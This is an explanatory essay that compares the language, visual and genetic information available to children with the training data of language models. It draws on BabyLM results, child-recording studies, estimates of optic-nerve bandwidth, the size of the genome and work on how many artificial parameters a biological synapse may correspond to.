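Frank (2026) uses hand-made transcripts of 42 children from two studies, one of them Hart and Risley's, in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*. The children heard an average of 1,537 words an hour. With 12 waking hours a day, that makes 561,000 words a month, or 20 million by the age of three. Frank gives 30 to 40 million as an approximate upper bound at that age. At the same average rate, a 13-year-old would have heard 88 million.

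Other estimates vary more. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives a lower bound of 100,000 words a month for children who hear little language and a soft upper bound of a million words a month. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) estimates a total of about 50 million words by age five. *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) also extrapolates from the Denver recordings but gets between 100 million and a billion words by age 13.

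| Estimate | Age | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Frank, 2026 | 3 | 20 million on average, 30–40 million at most |
| Frank, 2023 | 5 | 6–60 million |
| Bazin and colleagues | 5 | About 50 million |
| Denver rates, extended | 13 | 26–91 million |
| Lowest and highest averages across studies (972 and 2,729 words an hour), extended | 13 | 55–155 million |
| Mayer Martins and colleagues | 13 | 100 million to 1 billion |
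| Frank, 2023, with reading in the upper figure | 20 | 30–400 million |

A billion words by 13 is hard to believe. A child would have to hear almost 300 words a minute, about twice the speed of ordinary conversation, for 12 hours of every day since birth. The rest of the table is fairly consistent, given how much families differ. In Frank's data, a child one standard deviation above the average hears 1.7 times as many words as average. A reasonable figure for a 13-year-old is therefore 100 million words, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of two for a typical child and by much more for a particular one.

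### How large is the gap?

*Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) gives the usual comparison of 10^7 to 10^8 words for a child in early development with 10^12 to 10^13 for a large model. At Frank's average rate, a person would need about 1.5 million years to hear ten trillion words. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, says a human would need only 92,000 years to learn language at ChatGPT's rate. At Frank's rate, a person would hear about 600 billion words in that time, close to the 500 billion tokens on which GPT-3 trained, so the estimate is probably lower because it is based on an older model.

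The ratio exaggerates how inefficiently models learn language, because not all of those words go toward learning language. A large model also learns chemistry, case law and several programming languages, which no 13-year-old has learned. It may have learned most of its English grammar in a small fraction of its training. Finding out how much text a model needs to learn grammar requires training models on less text.

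### BabyLM

In the BabyLM challenge, first held in 2023, participants train a model from scratch on at most 10 million words in the Strict-Small track or 100 million in the Strict track. The organisers supply a mixture of text that includes transcribed conversation, speech addressed to children, and children's books. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announced a new track for the 2026 edition, with English, Dutch and Chinese.

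The main grammar test is BLiMP, which contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model passes a pair if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Individual people agree with the answer key nearly 90% of the time, and a group's majority vote agrees 96% of the time.

The best model that Bazin and colleagues review is GPT-BERT, the winner of the second challenge. It scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. GPT-BERT learns partly by filling in missing words, which lets it use the words on both sides of a gap. A listener has to take words in order, and so does a model that only predicts the next word. The best model of that kind in the review scored 75% after training on 100 million words.

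More recent scores aren't clearly better. According to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), the leading entries in the multilingual track on 6 May 2026 scored 80.75% for English, 81.70% for Dutch and 78.60% for Chinese, with the Dutch and Chinese entries trained on 50 million words each. Later entries may have improved on these scores. The rules have also become stricter. The first two challenges let participants train a model on its text any number of times, while the third and fourth allowed only ten passes.

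Even ten passes give a model more repetition than a child gets. A model that reads 100 million words ten times processes a billion words, whereas a child hears most sentences once. The organisers of the early challenges argued that people can also learn by revisiting their memories. Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers gave no evidence for this, and it seems unlikely that a toddler replays every sentence nine times.

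BabyLM's tests must also measure something much narrower than general ability. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the first winners beat Llama 2, a model trained on vastly more text. Yet Llama 2 could answer questions and write essays that no BabyLM entry could have managed.

### Why ten times the text helps so little

Increasing GPT-BERT's training data from 10 to 100 million words raised its score by only five points, which cut its errors by about a quarter, from 19% to 14%. If every further tenfold increase removed another quarter of the remaining errors, the model would need roughly a trillion words to reach the 96% that people achieve as a group. Two data points can't establish such a trend, but the calculation shows how gains this slow could lead to training sets as large as today's.

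Bazin and colleagues find that models do much of their learning in the first 10 million words. With 100 million, models score about the same on constructions they already handled well and improve little on those they handled badly. The clearest example of the latter is forming questions. To turn "the boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "can" to the front and says "can the boy who is smiling swim?" Someone who moved the first auxiliary verb, "is", would say "is the boy who smiling can swim?" Choosing correctly requires knowing which verb belongs to the main clause.

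On PoSH-Bench, a test of constructions like this, GPT-2 scored 65% overall after training on 10 million words but barely beat chance at forming questions. It did just as badly at forming questions after training on 50 million. On another kind of question, more text didn't help and sometimes lowered the scores. Most BabyLM entries also tended to follow rules about the surface of a sentence, such as which word comes first, rather than rules about its structure.

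One plausible reason is that everyday speech rarely includes the sentences that would correct a wrong rule. A model can do well on nearly all its training text with the surface rule, so training on more text of the same kind does little to correct it. Children hear the same kind of speech and still learn the right rule. The linguist Noam Chomsky concluded from this that they must be born with constraints on the grammars they consider, an argument known as the poverty of the stimulus.

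Bazin and colleagues disagree with researchers who take the success of language models as a refutation of Chomsky. They argue that models learn these constructions well only from far more text than a child's input, so the models don't yet show that a learner without innate constraints could learn them from what a child hears. They add, correctly, that the models' failures don't prove Chomsky right either, because another general-purpose learning method might succeed where GPT-2 failed.

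The type of text seems to matter less than its amount. GPT-2 got the same BLiMP score when trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children as on the same amount of Wikipedia, although in a different study it did better when trained on a child-oriented mixture than on Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues think a model that learned as children do should benefit more consistently from child-directed speech. This is less persuasive because it isn't clear that children need such speech. The researchers cite a study of the Tsimane, forager-farmers whose children hear very little of it.

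The tests may also favor models over people, because a model only has to rank two sentences, while a person can tell that a single sentence is wrong without seeing the alternative. Adult scores are a fair target for a model with a child's input, because children process grammar much as adults do by about age five. At that age they have heard at most about 60 million words, fewer than the limit for BabyLM's larger track.

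### Training on one household

BabyLM's mixture contains material that no single child would hear. Feng, Tan and Frank instead used transcripts from BabyView, a collection of videos from cameras worn by children aged 6 to 36 months. They trained a separate model on the transcripts from each of 20 English-speaking families, and another on all the families' transcripts combined.

The largest family provided 725,000 tokens, about a month of listening at Frank's average rate. All 20 families together provided 2.8 million, or about five months. Nobody has recorded as much as one child hears, so these models can show what a machine learns early on but not what it could learn from everything a child hears.

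| GPT-2 trained on | Grammar | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| One family, average | 55% | 50% |
| The largest family | 58% | 50% |
| All 20 families | 67% | 50% |

Guessing scores 50% on both tests. The grammar test, Zorro, uses simple vocabulary, and the knowledge test involves picking the more plausible of two everyday scenarios. Feng and colleagues kept only questions whose words all appeared in the recordings, so unfamiliar vocabulary doesn't explain the failure on world knowledge. Training on more text made the models better at identifying words with similar meanings, but they were still very poor at it.

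The same kinds of model did improve steadily on all the tests, including those of knowledge, as their training data grew to 200 million tokens of imaginary conversations between children and their caregivers. But GPT-4 wrote those conversations, after training on far more words than any child hears. Some of what it had learned presumably ended up in them, so they aren't a fair substitute for what a child hears.

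Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, compared households more carefully. They trained each model on exactly 100,000 words, about five days of listening, from the home of one of 16 children. They trained nine models per child to separate real differences from luck. Every child's models predicted new speech from that child's own home better than speech from the other homes, by an average of 0.77 bits per word. This means the models gave each next word about 1.7 times as much probability, on average, when the speech came from the child's own home.

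Most of this advantage came from vocabulary rather than from understanding a particular family. About 95% of it came from the 6% of words that hadn't appeared in the model's training text, such as names and unusual objects. A far simpler program, which mainly counts how often each word follows the four before it, produced almost the same pattern of similarity between homes. Models this small seem to learn mostly which words occur together.

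The earlier study had reported that models learned grammar much better from some families' speech than from others'. When Feng and Frank used the same amount of text from each family, those differences were small compared with the variation caused by the random choice of passages and the random starting point of training. Mixing speech from up to 18 children made the models better at predicting speech in general but did not clearly improve their grammar.

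### Children learn faster as they go

Children may need fewer words than models because they become better learners. A toddler can hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a preschooler may repeat "ibex" after a single visit to the zoo. In 2026, Frank tried to measure this change and find out whether language models show it too.

He used records of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. Parents had gone through a checklist of several hundred words at least three times, marking those their child said. Frank's model gives each word a difficulty δ and each child an ability θ, and the chance that the child says the word is

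P = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

Ability grows with age t, in months, as

θ = ξ + κ log(t/18) + a constant,

where ξ is the child's efficiency at 18 months and κ measures acceleration. If κ is 1, every word heard adds the same amount of evidence throughout childhood, as if identical drops were filling a bucket. If κ is greater than 1, later drops are bigger.

Suppose a child of 20 months has an even chance of saying "spoon". By 22 months the child has heard 10% more speech. If κ is 1, the odds rise by 10% and the chance goes from 50% to 52%. If κ is 12, the odds multiply by 1.1^12, or about 3.1, and the chance rises to 76%.

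Frank's estimates of κ for the five groups of children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. A model without acceleration fitted far worse in every group and implied that children would not learn some of the checklist's words until 21.

For the comparison, he trained GPT-2 on 24 million words of transcribed conversation with children, about as many as a three-year-old has heard. During training, he tracked the model's surprisal (how improbable a word is in context) for 609 words from the checklist. The rate at which surprisal fell gives a value of κ for each word, and the values clustered around 1. A single model reads the same text repeatedly, which isn't how children learn, so he also trained 180 separate models, each on between half a million and 24 million words. They showed no acceleration either.

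Overall, each doubling of the text removed about 20% of the error that training could still remove, whether the model had read one million words or ten million. Frank calculated the corresponding share for individual children and found that it rose with age.

The difference is large, but the two measurements aren't quite the same. A model's score depends on how well it predicts a word, and a child's on whether a parent has heard the child say it. Children often understand words they can't yet pronounce, so some of the acceleration may come from growing control of the mouth and tongue. Frank acknowledges this problem, and repeating the analysis with a direct test of vocabulary would help.

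He also had no word counts for the 1,841 children and used their age instead. This is probably a minor problem, because in four other sets of recordings the amount adults said per hour barely changed as children grew. A larger problem is that the formula starts counting at birth, when babies may learn little from individual words. If useful listening began at nine months, a κ of 12 would fall to about 7 for children between 18 and 27 months. That is still well above 1, so the acceleration looks real, though its size is uncertain.

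Frank suggests two kinds of cause. Memory and the speed of recognising words improve as the brain matures, and the words and grammar a child already knows help the child learn new ones. A child who knows "cup" and hears "pass me the cup and the whisk" can work out which object is the whisk. Easier input is a less likely cause, since parents don't usually adjust their speech closely to a child's level, and models don't learn better when they are given simple sentences first.

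Acceleration could plausibly explain part of the data gap, but this study doesn't measure how much. It also doesn't show whether models speed up later. Very large models can use a new word after one example in their instructions, but usually only after training on vastly more words than a child hears. If models also learn to learn, they may start much later than children do.

### Knowledge, reasoning and reading

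Models trained on little text learn grammar better than any other part of language. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the 2026 BabyLM tests, which cover world knowledge and entity tracking (following what happens to people and objects through a text) as well as grammar. In Mayer Martins and colleagues' experiments, a GPT-2 model trained on ten passes through 90 million words answered only 30% of the entity-tracking questions correctly.

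They then trained the model on feedback about its own stories. It continued a fairy-tale opening, and a larger model, Llama 3.1, rated the result for readability, coherence and creativity. Entity tracking rose to 33%, and storytelling improved much more. For a model already trained on 90 million words, a million words of this interactive training raised Llama's ratings as much as another 410 million words of ordinary training would have.

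This method may close less of the gap than it appears to, because the million words include only what the student read, not the 331,200 stories it wrote. The feedback also came from a model trained on an enormous amount of text, and that model's ratings were both the training goal and the measure of success. A model that had read only 20 million words learned to write longer stories, but they still scored almost zero. The result is stronger evidence that feedback helps a learner use what it already knows than that feedback replaces reading.

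Frank pointed out in 2023 that children who hear very little language can still learn a new board game at school, while models trained on human amounts of text could at best produce incoherent continuations. Three years of BabyLM have greatly improved the grammar of such models, but their reasoning is harder to compare with children's because no BabyLM test requires a model to learn an unfamiliar game or solve a new kind of problem.

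People also expect a capable machine to do much that children don't learn by listening. Saldaña Ulloa (2026) observes in *Reading Without a Reader* that writing is only about 5,000 years old and that every child has to be taught to read. Adults who never learned to read fail at tasks that seem trivial to people who can, such as manipulating the individual sounds in a word. Mathematics, law and programming take years of further instruction, mostly through text.

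Frank estimates that someone who reads two or three books a week adds about 10 million words a year, more than an average child hears from adults. A keen reader aged 20 might have taken in 400 million words in total. That total is the fairer comparison for a model that writes software or passes university exams, though the model has still been trained on 2,500 to 25,000 times as many words. The word count also leaves out the exercises and corrections that make a year of school more useful than a year of reading at random.

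People who hear the fewest words give a tighter upper bound on the words that general intelligence requires than keen readers do. Frank's lower estimate, which assumes 100,000 words a month and no reading, comes to 6 million words by the age of five and about 30 million by 20. If a person who has heard so few words can learn new games and solve unfamiliar problems, 30 million words are enough, at least for a learner that also has a child's sight, actions and inherited brain structure.

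## What does a child have to learn from besides words?

By the age of four, a child's brain has received from the eyes somewhere between about the same number of bytes as the text used to train a large language model and perhaps fifty times as many. Most of those bytes are repetitive or irrelevant, though, and people born blind can reason normally without any of them. A child also starts life with a brain shaped by evolution. The inherited information fits into less than a gigabyte of DNA, but it took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. What children can teach us about machines depends heavily on whether we count that evolution as training.

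### The data that reach the eye

The best-known estimate of how much data a child receives through sight comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun assumes that the optic nerves carry 20 megabytes per second, which gives a total of about 1.2 × 10^15 bytes. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, explains that rate as a million nerve fibres from each eye, each carrying ten bytes per second. A large language model of the time had trained on about 10^13 tokens, or 2 × 10^13 bytes, so the child had received over fifty times as much data.

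LeCun has also used much less favourable numbers. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him as saying that the optic nerve carries about one megabyte per second, which gives the child 5.8 × 10^13 bytes. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports his estimate of about 10^14 bytes for all the text on the internet. On these figures the child has received a little over half as much data as the model, a hundredfold change in the ratio from his other figures.

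*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) helps in choosing between the two rates. A strong stimulus can make the million fibres from one eye each fire about 50 times a second, and each spike carries about two bits. That gives at most 100 megabits per second for one eye, or 25 megabytes per second for both. LeCun's higher figure is close to this maximum. A child looking at a bedroom wall won't reach it, so the lower figure is probably nearer the average.

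### Why bytes exaggerate what a child can learn

The number of bytes in a signal is a poor measure of how much anyone can learn from it. Static on an untuned television has no patterns to compress, so it takes more bytes to store than any film, but no one can learn anything from it. Software can remove more than 99% of the data in ordinary video because each frame is so much like the last. A high-definition stream uses about 5 million bits per second, according to The New York Times (2024), but the same pictures would take about 1.5 billion uncompressed.

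Much of what remains is detail that no learner could predict, such as the texture of a carpet in a room it hasn't entered. In the published conversation *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun himself argues that a learner has to discard such detail and predict a more abstract description of the scene.

Le also reports his reply that a system learning without labels needs this repetition. That is true, because a learner can predict one part of a scene from another only if the two are related. But a child who stares at the same ceiling for an hour receives a lot of data and learns little from it. Lex Fridman, the interviewer, objected that language is already compressed. The sentence "things fall when you let go of them" takes a few dozen bytes and summarises many observations of falling objects.

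Zheng and Meister get a much smaller number by measuring behaviour, based on how many different actions a person could have chosen between in a given time. A fast typist produces ten characters a second, and each carries only about one bit because English is so predictable, so the rate is about 10 bits per second. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded studied a cube for 5.5 seconds before solving it. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in about 12 bits per second. Nearly all the activities they list fall between 5 and 50 bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this rate includes only information that changes the outcome of a task, so pressing a key slightly harder doesn't count.

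| What one counts | Rate | Total by age four |
|---|---|---|
| Optic nerves, LeCun's higher figure | 20 megabytes per second | 1,150 terabytes |
| Optic nerves, LeCun's lower figure | 1 megabyte per second | 58 terabytes |
| High-definition video stream | 5 megabits per second | 36 terabytes |
| Information used in behaviour | 10 bits per second | 72 megabytes |
| Words heard, at five bits each | 561,000 words a month | 17 megabytes |

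If the 72 megabytes were all that a child could learn from, the child would have only about four times as much data as words alone provide. Sight would then explain almost none of the gap between children and language models, which train on at least 10,000 times as many words.

But 10 bits per second is a limit on what a person can act on or deliberately remember, and a brain may also learn from sights that the person never notices. Zheng and Meister reply with an experiment in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes, so the orientations of the edges they saw covered only about 40 of the possible 180 degrees. This changed the wiring of the visual cortex, but learning that edges fall within a range 4.5 times narrower than usual amounts to only log₂(4.5), or about two bits.

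But a learner may need to see far more data than it keeps. Suppose you want to know how often a bent coin lands heads, to the nearest percentage point. You can write the answer in less than seven bits, but you would need around 10,000 flips to be reasonably sure of it. A kitten may similarly need thousands of images to learn two bits about the direction of edges, which is a much simpler fact than what a dog looks like from behind. The useful part of a child's visual data could be anywhere between a few megabytes and many terabytes, and nobody has a good way to measure it.

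### Growing up without sight or hearing

People born blind are a more direct test, because they receive none of the visual data in LeCun's estimate. Their other senses supply far fewer bytes. The nerve from each ear has about 30,000 fibres, compared with a million from each eye. Blind children are often slower to start reaching for objects and exploring a room, but many grow up to reason as well as sighted people, study at university and write books. They even learn a good deal about sight from conversation, such as the difference between glancing and staring. So general intelligence doesn't require visual data.

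Children can also do without hearing if they get language in some other way. Deaf children whose parents sign to them learn sign language at about the same ages as hearing children learn to speak. Those who don't encounter a full language until late in childhood often have lasting difficulty with its grammar. Missing out on a few megabytes of language can therefore harm a child's reasoning more than missing terabytes of visual data.

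Blind children can still hear and deaf children can still see, so these cases don't show that a child could manage with neither sense. Helen Keller, who was both deaf and blind, learned language from words her teacher spelled into her hand, but she had seen and heard normally until she was 19 months old. She could also still touch things, move around and get responses from other people. Nobody grows up with text alone, so we can't learn from sensory deprivation whether text alone would be enough.

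### Machines that see what a young animal sees

Researchers can also train a machine on what a child sees and hears. In a 2024 study, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues used video from a camera that one child wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings came to about 61 hours, roughly 1% of his waking life in that period. They trained a network to match each video frame with the words someone was saying at the time. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, the network picked the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

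This is impressive for so little data, and it suggests that seeing an object while hearing its name is enough to learn some nouns without any built-in knowledge of objects. But the test covered only 22 categories, mostly things one can point at. The network also read transcripts, so it didn't have to find the words in a stream of sound, as a baby must. The study gives no evidence that a few thousand more hours of video would teach it grammar or reasoning.

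An experiment with newborn chicks gives a closer comparison, because scientists can control everything a chick sees. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) describes chicks that hatched in darkness and spent their first week with a single virtual object, which turned through 60 degrees on a screen. In the second week the chicks recognised the object from 11 new angles, which they showed by spending more time near it than near an unfamiliar one.

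The researchers rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine and collected 80,000 images from a virtual animal moving around it. They used the images to train vision transformers, networks that divide a picture into patches and learn which patches to relate to each other. The networks were trained to represent two images similarly if they came within 0.3 seconds of each other, since successive views usually show the same thing. They then recognised the object from new angles at least as well as the chicks did.

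The test was easier for the networks in one way, because a small classifier on top of each network learned from labelled images of both objects, while the chicks got no labels and had never seen the second object. A version without labels also beat chance. It's also unclear whether the networks got less visual input than the chicks. They were trained on their images 100 times over, for a total of 8 million views. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a newborn takes in about 430,000 images a day, assuming its visual system learns ten times a second and it sleeps half the time. That would be about 3 million images in a week.

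For this one ability, a general-purpose network seems to need about as much visual data as a newborn animal. Animals look remarkably efficient if we count objects, since the chick saw only one, but much less so if we count views. Nobody has shown the same for anything as complex as conversation, where the gap in data between networks and children is still enormous.

### Choosing what to look at and try

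The networks in the chick experiment learned from a recording, whereas the chicks decided where to walk and what to look at. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026), Dupoux, LeCun and Malik argue that current AI lacks this kind of control over its own learning. They distinguish learning by observation from learning by action. A baby learns the sounds of its native language mainly by listening, but learns to walk by trying. Children also switch between the two. A toddler with a new toy might push buttons at random or watch another child use it first.

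Children can learn from much less data if they choose well what to try. A child who wants to know how far a full cup can tilt before it spills could test the middle of the remaining range each time, and seven attempts would narrow the answer to 1/128 of the original range. A child who only watched someone else tilt cups at random angles would need to see about 250 attempts to do as well. Real toddlers aren't so systematic, and many facts can't be learned by halving a range, so this example is close to the best case.

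LeCun observes that around the age when babies learn about gravity, many throw toys off a high chair one after another and watch them fall. He suggests that curiosity leads learners to try actions whose results they can't yet predict. A helium balloon fascinates these babies because they expect it to fall and it rises. Acting also helps a learner tell causes from coincidences, which is hard by observation alone.

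Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge, though, that machines that learn by acting often need enormous numbers of attempts even for simple tasks. Observation can help by teaching the learner what to pay attention to before it acts. Language models also differ less from children in this respect than they used to, because developers now train them partly on the models' own attempts at programming and mathematics problems, where a computer can check the answer. Active choice probably helps explain why children need less data than language models, but none of these studies measures how much it contributes.

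### What fits in a genome

A newborn's brain already has some structure, but the genome is too small to store the strength of each connection individually. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so carries two bits, for a total of 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Specifying the strengths of 10^14 synapses at 4.7 bits each would take 470 terabits, about 76,000 times as much, and a list of which neurons connect to which would take even more. Less than 775 megabytes is available for the brain, because the genome also has to build the rest of the body.

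Only large nervous systems have too many connections for the genome to specify individually. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a complete table of which neurons connect to which has about 91,000 entries. Its genome holds some 200 million bits, so evolution could in principle have specified every connection.

The genome has to use rules to specify the wiring of a large brain. Zheng and Meister point out that the human retina has many millions of neurons but only about 100 types, and that a neuron's type largely determines its connections. A table of which types connect to which would need only 10,000 entries, and it would work for a retina of any size. The genome can also store rules for changing synapses after an experience, and drives that affect which experiences an animal has. A chick, for instance, can inherit a tendency to follow the first conspicuous object it sees. In nature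 that is usually a hen, so the chick doesn't need to inherit a picture of its mother.

In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from inherited structure of this kind rather than from clever learning. Animals are born with highly organised connections, which let them learn quickly. The genome is too small to list all these connections, so evolution had to compress them through what he calls the genomic bottleneck. In his slides, Zador says more bluntly that animal learning is no better than machine learning.

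Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and two colleagues tested the idea on artificial networks in 2024. They gave each unit in a large network a short label, much like a cell type. A much smaller network served as the genome and calculated the strength of the connection between any two units from their labels. The researchers trained the small network so that the large one it generated would perform well from the start. This compressed several standard networks by several orders of magnitude. Before any further training, some of the generated networks did nearly as well as fully trained ones. On harder problems, the compressed networks also adapted better to new tasks.

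The experiment shows that a small set of rules can produce useful innate skills, though in networks far simpler than a brain. An article from CSHL, the laboratory where Zador works, describes his more speculative suggestion that the genome's small capacity helps make us intelligent. A genome with no room for details has to store general rules, which may be more useful in a changing world. The networks' better performance on new tasks fits this idea but doesn't show that evolution worked this way.

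### Does evolution count as training?

Zador's view implies that it is unfair to compare a child's data with a language model's, because the model starts from random numbers while the child starts with the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolutionary search. If so, a language model's training has to supply what a person gets from both evolution and childhood, and its need for so much data is less surprising. The 30 million words that may be enough for some people would then be a very poor guide to how much data a machine needs if it starts with nothing.

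The opposite view is that evolution corresponds to the work of engineers, who spend years trying out network designs and learning rules. Nobody counts the data from their failed experiments as part of a model's training data. The chick study gives this view some support, since networks with no built-in knowledge of objects or space learned to recognise an object from the same views the chicks saw. The size of the genome gives it more support. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, about 450 times as much as the genome, so a baby can't inherit anything like the store of facts that a model acquires in training.

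We also shouldn't add up everything our ancestors saw and heard. An animal may take in terabytes during its life, but its offspring don't inherit its memories. Natural selection depends only on which animals reproduce and how much, so although evolution was a very long search, very little of each animal's experience affected the next generation's genes.

The disagreement becomes easier to settle if we separate the size of the inheritance from the cost of finding it. A child is a working example of a learner that needs only a lifetime of experience and a starting description of at most 775 megabytes, along with a cell that can read it. That is enough to set an upper bound on the data needed by the best possible method, however long evolution took to produce the description. (A living cell does a lot of work in turning DNA into a brain, so a computer might need a longer description.)

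If engineers can work out the important rules for themselves or copy them from brains, they may be able to train a machine on something like a child's data. If they have to find the rules by trial and error, they could need far more data than any child receives. Dupoux and colleagues propose one such search, in which an outer process, modelled on evolution, adjusts a machine's starting state and how it controls its own learning, while an inner process lets each version learn from experience. Every adjustment has to be tested on a simulated lifetime, so the method could use an enormous amount of data even though the learner it produces would need very little.

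## Does one synapse do the work of one parameter?

Probably not, as one synapse could be equivalent to more or less than one parameter. A synapse belongs to a cell that does more than an artificial unit, so matching one synapse could take several parameters. But brains need many copies of the same connection and use each one rarely, so a machine might need only a hundredth or even a thousandth of a parameter per synapse. The brain's 10^14 synapses could therefore correspond to anything from about 200 billion to 600 trillion parameters.

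### A neuron that takes a network to imitate

A unit in an artificial network multiplies each input by a connection strength, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. A real neuron receives most of its inputs on dendrites, branching fibres that do some processing before a signal reaches the cell body.

Some dendrites can do things that a single artificial unit can't, such as responding to either of two inputs but not to both together. Suppose a unit fires when its total input exceeds 1. If input A adds 1.2 and input B adds 1.3, the unit fires for either one, but it also fires for both, because they add up to 2.5. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes dendrites whose electrical spikes are largest when a stimulus is just strong enough to trigger them and shrink as the stimulus gets stronger. Such a dendrite can respond to A or B alone but not to both together.

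Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured how large an artificial network has to be to imitate one neuron. They fed random input spikes to a detailed computer simulation of a pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex. They then trained networks of various sizes to predict, for every millisecond, the cell's voltage and whether it would fire.

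As a check, they first imitated a much simpler model neuron, which only adds its inputs and fires at a threshold, and one artificial unit was enough. Imitating the pyramidal cell took a network with seven layers, each processing the output of the one before, and 128 channels per layer. Given one moment when the cell fired and one when it didn't, this network assigned a higher spike probability to the moment when it fired 99.1% of the time.

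The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives five to eight layers. ELSC, the research centre where the team worked, translates the result in its *In the Spotlight* into 600 to 900 simple artificial neurons for one real neuron.

Most of this complexity comes from NMDA receptors, proteins at the synapse that let charged particles into the cell. They respond strongly only if the voltage around them is already raised, usually because nearby synapses have just been active, and their effect lasts for tens of milliseconds. The effect of one synapse therefore depends on where and when others are active, so their effects don't simply add up. In *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons*, for example, two inputs in quick succession could make a simulated cell with these receptors fire. When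 Beniaguev and colleagues removed the receptors from their own simulation, a network with a single layer of 128 units between input and output was enough to imitate the cell.

Human neurons may be harder to imitate than rat neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that the dendrites of one type of human cell can produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 in the rat.

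### From ten million parameters to eight thousand

Beniaguev and colleagues warn that the size of their network is only an upper bound on the cell's complexity, because a smaller network might imitate the cell equally well. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) found much smaller networks that imitate the same simulated cell to the same standard. Dividing a network's parameter count by the cell's 1,278 inputs gives the number of parameters per synapse.

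| Network | Parameters | Parameters per synapse |
|---|---|---|
| Beniaguev and colleagues' network | 10 million | 7,800 |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 | 210 |
| Spieler and colleagues' model | 53,000 | 41 |
| The same model with inputs grouped into branches | 8,000 | 6 |

The original network has no memory, so it has to reprocess the recent input at every step. Spieler and colleagues gave their model internal quantities that fade slowly, much as a neuron's voltage and chemical concentrations do. Ten to 20 of these were enough for accurate predictions. The cell being modeled was the same, so the thousandfold reduction came from choosing a design that suits the task.

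Even six parameters per synapse may be too many for a fair comparison. Describing the strengths of the cell's synapses takes 1,278 parameters, which leaves about 6,700 for how it combines its inputs. A real cortical neuron with 7,000 synapses and equally complex internal rules would need only about two parameters per synapse.

Many neurons could also share those rules. Beniaguev and colleagues suggest that learning changes only a neuron's synapses, which correspond to the first layer of their network, while the later layers stay fixed. If a million neurons of one type follow the same rules, a machine has to store them only once, and the number of parameters per synapse falls to almost exactly one. The machine would still have to do the extra calculations for every neuron. But Spieler and colleagues cite evidence that experience also changes dendrites, so some of the 6,700 numbers may differ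 from cell to cell.

The extra complexity also seems useful. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, built networks from these model neurons and divided a fixed number of parameters between more neurons and more complex ones. The tasks included adding two spoken digits and predicting the next character in Wikipedia text. On both, networks did best between the extremes of very simple neurons and very few neurons.

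When the researchers quadrupled the parameter budget on the Wikipedia task, the best design went from 512 neurons with 15 memory units each to 1,024 neurons with 25 each. A brain built from complex cells may therefore do more with its connections than a network of simple units would. But the experiment counted the parameters inside each neuron toward the budget, and the networks were tiny by current standards, so it doesn't show that a synapse is worth many parameters in a well-designed machine.

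### Copying a cell is harder than doing its job

A machine may not need to predict every spike to the millisecond. *Dendrites and Efficiency* cites a 2003 study by Poirazi and Mel in which a network with only two layers could predict a pyramidal cell's average firing rate. If the cells that receive its signals respond mainly to that average, most of the computation used to predict exact spikes is unnecessary. Exact timing does matter in some parts of the brain, such as those that locate a sound from the tiny delay between its arrival at one ear and the other. Nobody knows how much of the cortex depends on exact timing.

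Steven Byrnes illustrates this difference with the Super Nintendo, which takes far more computation to reproduce exactly than to imitate well enough for its games to run. Simulating the hardware in still more detail takes even more computation. In 2011, a program that simulated every transistor of early video games couldn't run *Pong*, from 1972, at full speed on the fastest PC available.

But the rough imitations often needed corrections for particular games, which programmers could make because they knew what the game was supposed to look like. Neuroscientists don't have that advantage with a cortical neuron, and ELSC leaves open which of the cell's abilities the brain uses. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that a machine needs thousands of parameters per synapse, but it doesn't show how many it does need.

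Byrnes thinks a synapse may do much less than one parameter. He points to a model of pyramidal cells in which about ten neighbouring synapses must be active together to trigger a spike in a dendrite, and any one such group can trigger it. The model cell therefore performs only the logical operations AND and OR, and ten synapses make up a single working connection. He suspects that neighbouring groups of neurons also duplicate each other's connections, which could raise the number to 100 or more synapses per connection.

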